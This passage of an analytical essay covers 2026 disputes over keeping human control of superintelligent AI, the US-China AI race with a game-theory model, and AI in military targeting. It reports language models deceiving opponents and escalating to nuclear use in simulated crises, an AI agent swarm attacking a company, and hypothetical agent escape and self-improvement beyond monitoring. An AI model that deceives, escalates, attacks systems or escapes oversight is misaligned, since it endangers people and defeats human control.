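Ball opposes handing control to AI even if it goes well. In *The Silent Consensus* he allows that people might benefit tremendously if the machines cared about them, but in *These Parchment Barriers* he writes that no amount of scientific discovery or economic growth would be worth the loss of autonomy. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account in The Harvard Salient, reports that his lecture also argued from history. He said that people are entitled to go on running civilisation because they built it, and that AI may join what remains a human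 conversation.

This argument is weak as it stands. A company's founder can be a terrible manager, and nobody now alive built more than a tiny part of civilisation. The Harvard Salient complains that Ball has no account of virtue or value to explain why human control is worth defending. It adds that his remedies might include restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The second complaint is more damaging, because Ball himself considers concentrated power the most serious long-term risk, and human control would do little for most people if only a few held it.

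Self-government is a better foundation for his view. Part of its value is protective, since people who can remove their rulers can make them pay attention and can correct mistakes. A sceptic could answer that a reliably wise and kind AI wouldn't need removing. But before people gave up the power to remove it, they would have to know that it was reliable and would stay that way.

Self-government may also be valuable in itself, as Amodei argues in a November post that Mowshowitz reproduces. He writes that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but he thinks people shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination even if it is true, and that the same applies to government by AI. Medicine already follows a similar principle, since doctors respect a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment even when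 they think she is wrong.

Unlike a patient, who risks only her own life, a majority that makes a bad decision imposes it on children, foreigners and everyone who voted the other way. Self-government can therefore justify accepting somewhat worse decisions, but it is harder to see how it could justify an unlimited number of avoidable deaths.

People can delegate some decisions without giving up authority altogether. Many democracies let central bankers set interest rates, because voters and politicians would probably do it worse. The legislature can change the bankers' instructions or take the power back, and it can ask independent economists to explain what the bank has done. Delegating a decision to AI would be much the same, as long as people could still take it back and could tell when they should.

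The danger is that people keep the legal right to make the final decision but lose the practical ability to make it. A hospital that has employed nobody to read scans for 20 years can cancel its AI contract at any time, but it would then have no staff who could read them.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began arguing publicly over these questions in November 2026. Early that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people shouldn't cede control of the future to superintelligence and that this "should ultimately constrain AI progress". The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that he also opposed a future in which people perform whatever tasks AI considers worthy of reward. He was apparently criticizing Amodei, whose essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) had described one possible economy in which AI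 systems distribute resources to people according to what the systems think it makes sense to reward. Amodei had added that these judgments could derive from human values.

At a conference later that month, Altman called a gradual handover "a terrible idea". He said that preventing it meant taking into account competitive pressure and accidental as well as intentional transfers of control. Ball's company is an example of both kinds of transfer, because its managers intend each step but may never intend the overall result.

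On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpoge said that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Two days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a post about what he thought it meant. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his claim that AI is now intelligent enough to far surpass people in every field, and lacks only know-how in particular fields, experiments and what he calls plumbing. Wang expects AI to automate AI research too, because he considers that much less demanding than proving the Riemann Hypothesis. He thinks progress might then become too fast for people to understand or monitor. He finds it hard to imagine people controlling unlimited recursive self-improvement, or a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are.

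Wang criticised the "lazy" belief in his industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is to make it safe. He wants technology that gives everyone more agency, and he says the whole industry will probably have to leave its "default path" to achieve it. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* points out that he doesn't say whether Meta is on that path. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces a follow-up in which he mentions Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and cites Zuckerberg's call for AI companies to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers instead of for self-improvement. The minority left for self-improvement could still be large, since even a tenth of these companies' computing power is a lot.

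Mills's report, published on 25 November, cited unnamed sources who said that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Axios stood by the report. Both accounts could be accurate, since Mills was partly describing employees' views and Amodei was describing his own. Mowshowitz, who is critical of the companies' plans, found the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

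In his reply, Amodei says people confuse turning government over to AI, which he rejects, with letting AI complete larger tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. He thinks the latter could save many lives, but he gives several reasons to limit it. AI that builds its own successors might improve faster than people can control. Some deployments might have to slow down or stop so that workers can adapt. People may be unable to trust AI's research on alignment, and they may prefer to do some things themselves even if AI does them better.

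The distinction is clear enough for a cancer drug but becomes harder to apply as AI takes on more tasks. Suppose AI drafts a government's budget, assesses every benefits claim, inspects the factories and recommends a verdict on each appeal. Each task may have been sensible to automate, and nobody has turned government over to AI, yet ministers may have very little left to decide. Amodei says the hard cases have no easy answers and that no single person or body should settle them all.

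Amodei also criticized some rival chief executives for "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He meant that they repeat slogans about human control, or about AI being "just a tool", without substantially changing what their companies build. Microsoft's Suleyman agreed with him.

This has some merit, because the leading companies all sell agents, whatever their executives say about AI as a tool. But companies that talk about human control have also made some real sacrifices. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Meta delayed Muse. According to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. These decisions delayed models without obviously changing how much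 the models would leave people to decide, and to that extent Amodei's complaint applies to his own company too.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and want developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. This is a significant concession from a company trying to build superintelligence, because it means solving alignment wouldn't be enough to keep people in control. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and thinks every leading company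 should make the same commitment.

A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity records how well a language model predicts text. If a passage has N words and the model gave the word that actually came next a probability of pᵢ at each point, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. If that probability rises to 1/10, the perplexity falls to 10, so lower is better. Real models predict pieces of words, but the idea is the same. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress despite the commercial sensitivity.

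A computer can calculate perplexity without anyone marking an exam, but perplexity is an awkward way to compare AI with people. Language models predict the next word far better than people do, and did so years before they could manage most office work, so a model could far surpass people on this measure and still do office work badly. Perplexity also changes with the choice of text, so companies would have to agree on a common test. Two models with the same perplexity could also differ greatly in power if one had learned to use computers and pursue goals for days at a time.

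For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can monitor the model, which is closer to what matters. Altman says the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and people become more capable. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a limit that can rise is still a limit if someone other than the developer judges the evidence and can refuse to raise it. But if each company judges its own evidence, Downes is probably right.

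### Whether any alternative would last

Mowshowitz's objection applies to all the companies. He says their leaders know that a handover is unpopular and a bad solution, but have nothing better. In his account, they talk about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps with help from wiser AIs, will work something out. He thinks every alternative he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last. He knows of only one plan that avoids both a handover and something at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

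He takes one alternative from Boaz Barak more seriously than most. Barak wants people to use AI to monitor and control other AI, so that aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak agrees that the industry isn't on course to achieve this. It would require a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

Stability is a demanding requirement. Suppose ten companies could each build a system beyond some agreed limit, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so each year. The chance that all ten stay within the limit for a decade is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If inspections and penalties cut each company's chance of a breach to 0.1% a year, the chance that the limit holds rises to about 90%. Promises from well-meaning executives are therefore unlikely to be enough, but enforcement could make a very large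 difference. A breach might also do limited damage if the other companies' systems could detect and contain it, as Barak hopes.

Mowshowitz's preferred plan, a ban on superintelligence, has the same problem, because it would also have to hold for every company in every year. Compliance may be easier to check, since inspectors would only have to establish whether a company was building such a system. Under OpenAI's proposal, somebody would also have to judge whether people could still control the system.

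## Rivalry between states and AI in military decisions

Even if every American company kept to a limit on AI, a Chinese company might not. Andreessen makes this point at the end of *Why AI Will Save the World*. He writes that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" and that the United States and the West do not. He says the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control China's population and will spread it abroad through 5G networks, development loans and consumer apps such as TikTok. Fortune (2023) quotes his slogan for the contest, "We win, they lose". His plan, as Wladawsky-Berger (2023) summarises it, is to let companies of every size build AI as fast as they can, with no regulatory barriers to open-source models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

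This is a version of the comparison claim in which the danger of delay comes from a rival government. It needs three premises:

1. The country that leads in AI gains lasting power over the others.
2. The leader's values spread with its technology.
3. If the United States holds back, China won't.

Someone could accept all three and still ask how much safety the United States should give up to stay ahead.

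### Does a lead last?

The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A few months earlier, it had estimated that open models from any country trailed the best models by about three months. These figures compare published models, so the gap between unpublished models could be wider or narrower. Amodei gives a similar estimate, saying that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

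A seven-month lead matters more the faster AI is improving. Suppose a single number could measure how useful a country's AI is to its army. If that number doubles every year, a seven-month lead makes a country's AI about 1.5 times as useful as its rival's (2^(7/12) ≈ 1.5). If AI starts building its own successors and the number doubles every month, the same lead makes it 128 times as useful (2⁷). The first premise is therefore much more plausible to people who expect recursive self-improvement than to Andreessen, who regards AI as code that people own and control.

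The four years when only the United States had atomic bombs are a mildly reassuring precedent for one country having a large lead in AI. The United States did not conquer the Soviet Union or stop it from building its own bombs. But it had few bombs at first, and a country with far better AI might be able to disable its rival's weapons without killing anyone, which could make it more willing to act.

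In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what a country leading the AI race would be ahead in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, more drone factories, and more hospitals and government offices that use AI every day. A higher benchmark score doesn't provide the minerals to build a drone or the trained crew to operate it. He would worry about a specific gap, such as Chinese cyberattacks that American systems couldn't detect or recover from. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's effects come from its use, though their forecast leaves out military AI.

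This premise is also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's own claim that governments can't keep AI from criminals and terrorists. If they can't, the United States can't keep it from China for long either, especially if American companies give their models away.

He could reply that chips are much harder to copy than code. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek as saying in 2024 that his problem had never been money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips". He also said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. In a paper on how the contest might stand in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should mainly avoid squandering it.

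Chinese companies have also learned to be economical because of the shortage. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a White House estimate that the United States has 74% of the world's computing power. According to data it cites from the measurement company Larridin, some Chinese models can handle about three quarters of the engineering tasks Larridin tracks, at about a fifth of the cost of American models. So the United States may keep the best models for years but lose its majority of users.

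### Do the leader's values spread?

The second premise is partly about those users. Chinese open models made up 41% of last year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to figures Kumari cites. *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026), which Andreessen's firm published about his partner Ben Horowitz, warns that the values encoded in these models will shape how billions of devices interpret everything from the Tiananmen Square massacre to free speech.

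In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. The agency isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can check for this bias by asking the models about Tiananmen Square.

Yet the same openness lets users change what they download. In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions it had avoided, and published the result. A company that uses a Chinese model to sort invoices may never see its answers to political questions. The premise is stronger for apps and networks that a Chinese company still runs, because users can't retrain them, and the company can collect users' data or change what they see.

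A government that buys surveillance cameras and software to track dissidents probably wanted to track them already. China does harm by making this cheaper, but American companies could also sell such systems if their government allowed it. An American lead would therefore protect freedom abroad only if the United States blocked sales to some governments.

Building advanced AI first might not protect freedom even at home. Ball worries that a state with automated soldiers and officials would need its citizens less, and that worry applies to whichever country builds them first. Bauschard adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to matter more than factories, armies and alliances, nobody should assume that the United States would still control it.

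### Would China match American restraint?

Chinese official statements can be read in more than one way. In Senate testimony, Tarun Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, cited President Xi Jinping's April 2025 speech to the Politburo. Chhabra took it as evidence that the Communist Party knows where it is behind and is mobilising vast resources to catch up with and overtake the United States. In the same speech, Xi emphasised practical applications and said that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable.

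When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the state-run newspaper Global Times attacked him. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the newspaper's complaint that Amodei wanted to hold back China's development and exclude it from the global governance of AI. Later that month, the Chinese government agreed to talks with the United States about AI's risks. The two reactions are compatible, since China might accept a limit that applied equally to both countries but reject one that preserved an American lead.

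Salib (2026) takes roughly this view in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. He thinks China will never agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade if China won't accept mutual limits. Such a threat could persuade China to negotiate, or it could convince Chinese leaders that they need to become independent of American technology sooner.

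Earlier attempts at restraint had mixed results. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States wouldn't be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them within two months and mostly kept to it. Other countries could detect nuclear explosions from far away but couldn't see inside Soviet laboratories. AI training runs are also harder to observe than nuclear tests, although the largest data centres are hard to hide.

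### How talk of a race can start one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China was trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. China wanted to be strong in AI, but its policies focused more on industry and public services. American executives and officials nevertheless cited a race as a reason to build faster and regulate less. He fears that such claims could start the race they describe, because they give Chinese leaders a reason to compete and make cooperation look naive.

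His evidence about China dates from 2025, and Chinese policy may have changed since. If it has, his supporters could say that American rhetoric helped to change it, while Andreessen's supporters could say that he was right about China all along. The practical part of the warning doesn't depend on who is right, because a government can arm against China without telling it that losing would be the end.

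The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the related assumption that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence wins. If Washington and Beijing both believe this, each has a reason to act before the other succeeds. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to building it, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort while it still could. A very large lead might therefore make war more likely just before the lead became secure.

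In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate with it against a common threat. He acknowledges that the study didn't test political leaders, but leaders in democracies have to worry about what the public will accept.

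### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a small mathematical model to study both concerns, the size of a lead and the hostility between rivals. In one case, two teams know each other's capabilities, c₁ and c₂, and each chooses a safety level, s₁ or s₂, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the higher value of c − s builds powerful AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster for everyone.

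A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival wins safely. The number e, also between 0 and 1, measures the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins as long as nobody causes a disaster, while at e = 1 it considers a safe victory by its rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team 1 is ahead by d = c₁ − c₂. Team 2 can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s₁ − d, which gives team 2 an expected payoff of almost s₁ − d. If it lets team 1 win, it can expect (1 − e)s₁. It therefore prefers to overtake if

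s₁ − d > (1 − e)s₁, which means s₁ > d/e

Team 1 wants to be as safe as it can without giving team 2 a reason to overtake, so it chooses

s₁ = d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. Team 2 could then win with a safety level of just under 0.3, but it can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from losing, so it has no reason to overtake. The table gives the winner's safety for other leads.

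| Lead | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

Supporters of export controls can cite the model because a larger lead makes the winner safer, and supporters of diplomacy can cite it because lower enmity does too. Halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. But a single policy can change both. Restrictions on chips, for example, make the winner safer only if they raise the lead by a larger percentage than they raise enmity. If they raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise enmity from 0.4 to 0.75, the winner's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

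In the model, how far the leader can slow down also depends on enmity. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so it can be only as cautious as its lead allows. At lower enmity, the leader can be more cautious than that because the follower also takes some care. The follower does so because it prefers a safe loss to a dangerous win.

No one knows how to convert seven months into a value of d, so the model can't be used to calculate how cautious the United States can be without falling behind. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, but countries would probably keep competing after the first powerful system appeared. It assumes that both teams know the risks exactly and agree on them, but a government that thought warnings of disaster were exaggerated would race harder than the formula predicts. It leaves out the possibility that the teams could negotiate, inspect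 each other or steal each other's work.

The researchers also compared teams that knew each other's capabilities with teams that didn't, and found that more knowledge increased the danger, an awkward result for advocates of openness. The formula suggests a reason, since two teams that know they are almost level can take hardly any precautions without risking losing the race. A treaty may require inspections, but without a treaty, inspections could show the trailing team how close it is to the leader.

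### Two proposals to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) accepts much of the argument about China but still wants to slow AI development. By "pacing" he means giving companies enough time to make each advance safe, with outside evaluators to confirm that it is, rather than stopping. He says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July.

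His plan has three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

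How far the second step can go depends on China. According to Bauschard, Amodei says that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Bauschard also quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would leave China able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. In terms of the race model, Amodei is assuming an enmity of about 1. That may be a prudent assumption about a rival with nuclear weapons, but it leaves out any caution the rival might choose for its own sake, since a Chinese government that lost control of its AI would be in as much danger as anyone.

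As Kumari reports, Amodei would also try to extend the lead over the next three to five years by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping smuggling and preventing the theft of models. He describes possible agreements with China that vary in ambition. The two countries could ban some dangerous uses, test models for the worst risks, set up a global standards body or limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He considers a broad limit on AI progress much harder because the incentive to cheat could be enormous. Any agreement would need either strong verification or a scope narrow enough that cheating wouldn't give one side a decisive military advantage.

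On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for regulation. Developers would have to assess risks before training a leading model, using it internally or releasing it. Government bodies or approved third parties would test models and audit companies, and officials could block training or release. Evaluators would get the access he proposed in September, and companies would have to meet higher safety standards as their models became more capable.

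The remaining principle is a speed limit. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, which exempts research on safety and security.

Such waits could use up much of the American lead. If the lead is nine months and each wait lasts a full 90 days, the waits for three new models would exhaust it. The actual loss should be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models in the meantime. Amodei evidently thinks short delays matter, since he called his own company's six-week delay "very substantial" for this kind of race, according to Freedom Bunker.

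Critics attack the proposal from opposite sides. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States has a larger effective lead than Amodei allows, because a country that can follow the frontier may not be able to push it much further. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. This is a good question, because Amodei's argument about authoritarian states doesn't count against a pause that they also observe. Freedom Bunker reports the opposite complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, who says Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all, particularly on the advice of Amodei, whose company is winning.

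### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. He said the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead, and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters account cited by Kumari. But on 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. The White House said the talks would take place by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

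*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both countries' announcements. The Americans call the talks a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese call them a dialogue on AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry, when asked about the term, said it respected the American wording. The difference matters little so far, but if an agreement limited "superintelligence", both sides would need to mean the same thing by the word.

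Neither announcement mentions limits on how fast AI should advance. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the governments to discuss that question in September. The think tank IFP recommends that the two governments use the talks to write joint guidelines for periods of rapid progress and prepare ways to check compliance. It notes that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to develop the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

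The warning channel could have a practical use, but it still needs a lot of work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, then agree with the other on which ones were serious enough to pass on. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory and shut down a hospital in Shanghai, a quick call might keep Chinese officials from treating the accident as an attack. But they would have to believe the caller, and a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose would also say it was an accident.

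Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that these limited results may be about as much as the relationship allows. China is behind, but close enough to believe it can catch up. At a meeting in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He added that they would share ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". If they do, they will be cooperating on safety while competing for the lead, as the race model implies they should.

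### Better advice for commanders

Andreessen expects AI advice to improve war itself by "minimizing risk, error, and unnecessary bloodshed", as Fortune quotes him.

Some terrible mistakes in war come from bad information. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and its databases still listed the embassy at an old address. A program that compared each target with current maps, diplomatic lists and recent photographs might well have detected the mistake. Similar software could estimate how far a blast would reach or warn a pilot that a bus was approaching a bridge.

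These tools would improve each decision if people used them at the old pace, but armies also want them so they can make more decisions. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco described how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven system, which combines data from satellites, drones and other sources and helps staff choose targets. With it, about 20 people could do work that had taken roughly 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

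More strikes can produce more mistakes even when the error rate falls. Suppose a headquarters finds ten possible targets a day, two of whom are civilians, and its analysts have ten hours to review them. They spend an hour on each target and catch one of the two mistakes. With AI, the headquarters finds 100 possible targets a day, only ten of whom are civilians. The analysts now have six minutes for each target and catch two of the ten mistakes, so they miss eight a day instead of one.

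| | Strikes a day | Mistaken strikes a day | Share of strikes that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| With AI | 98 | 8 | 8% |

The headquarters can truthfully report that AI has lowered its error rate, even though the number of mistaken strikes has risen eightfold. An optimist could reply that 90 accurate strikes a day might end the war much sooner and save lives overall. That depends on the enemy giving up, and people who see their neighbours killed by mistake may fight for longer.

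The Israeli army's war in Gaza suggests how brief human review of AI-selected targets can become. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Some also said their commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a single junior militant. The army disputed this account, saying that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that army rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

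If the officers' account is accurate, the software was only one of the causes. Commanders chose how many civilian deaths to accept and how little time to spend on each case, and a more accurate system would not have changed either choice. But without software to produce the names, the army would have had far fewer people to consider bombing. A human signature on each strike would satisfy a rule that a person must approve it, even if that person had no real chance to say no.

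Deference to AI makes this worse. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a person or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and those with more came closer to a sensible balance. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers might do better. But the participants were also in no danger, while an officer under fire has less time and may expect more trouble for ignoring a correct warning than for following a false one.

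### Language models in simulated crises

Several research teams have tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. Rivera and colleagues, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), had models run eight imaginary countries over two simulated weeks. Each country could choose every day from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, often suddenly, and built up arms even in scenarios that began without a conflict. A few runs ended in nuclear strikes, mostly with a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI hadn't trained to follow instructions or behave safely.

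Comparing the models with people is more informative, because people escalate too. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave more than 200 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many choices but differed significantly on some individual actions. The players' backgrounds also had surprisingly little effect on the models' choices, even when the researchers described the players as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

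The choice of model also affects the advice. In 2025, researchers at CSIS and Scale AI tested seven models on hundreds of foreign policy scenarios and found that some recommended escalation much more often than others. Several also recommended it more often to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. A minister who didn't know this could think a recommendation came from an analysis of the crisis when it came from how the supplier had trained the model.

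Newer models reason much better but haven't become reliably peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, and no model ever surrendered or fully accepted its opponent's demands. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in those with a deadline.

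These results shouldn't be taken as forecasts of what a president with an AI adviser would do. The models were playing games in which nobody could die, and they may have learned from fiction and strategy texts in which crises usually get worse. In most of the studies they also made the decisions alone, whereas a leader might reject an adviser's reckless suggestion, and another AI could criticise it. But the studies are evidence against the assumption that a more intelligent adviser will be more peaceful. The models in Payne's study could follow their opponents' reasoning, and they often used that understanding to decide when to escalate.

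### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together. Neither country gave up anything it was known to want, and the statement had no means of verification. Still, officials in both countries can cite it if a general proposes to automate the decision.

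The statement covers the decision but not the warnings and advice that come before it. A president might have ten minutes to respond to a reported missile launch. If an AI has combined the radar and satellite data, estimated the chance that the attack is real and ranked the possible responses, she still makes the final decision but has almost nothing except the AI's output to base it on.

In September 1983, a Soviet early warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't entirely trust the system, which he knew was new. He was right. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite warning. An AI might make the same inference about the number of missiles, perhaps faster. But a future officer who had seen a system give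 correct warnings for 20 years might lack the distrust that helped Petrov.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed about who should set such limits. Anthropic had signed a contract with the department worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the department was using Claude on classified networks. In early 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

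On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label the government had normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the defence department the same day and said the agreement kept people responsible for the use of force. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

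The department's best argument is about legitimacy. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and an army can't let its suppliers decide during a war which orders to obey. People who object to Amodei deciding how fast AI should advance have some reason to agree with this argument.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because present systems aren't reliable enough to choose whom to kill, an objection that might not apply to later ones. A supplier is in a good position to judge its product's reliability, just as an engine manufacturer may refuse to certify its engine for a particular aircraft. Allowing "every lawful use" would not have settled much, because the department's own directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the department can rewrite it.

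The department also has a military reason to want autonomy. An enemy that jams the radio link can stop a drone that needs an operator's approval for each attack, but not one that chooses its own targets. Once one side has autonomous drones and good jammers, the other will lose many drones if it insists on approving every strike. A mutual ban would reduce that pressure but would be hard to enforce, because the two kinds of drone can look identical and a software update can turn one into the other.

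## How the optimistic accounts treat catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death, the lasting collapse of society or a permanent loss of human control. Forethought and Buterin built their programmes around reducing this risk. Most other optimists think people exaggerate it, but they disagree about why.

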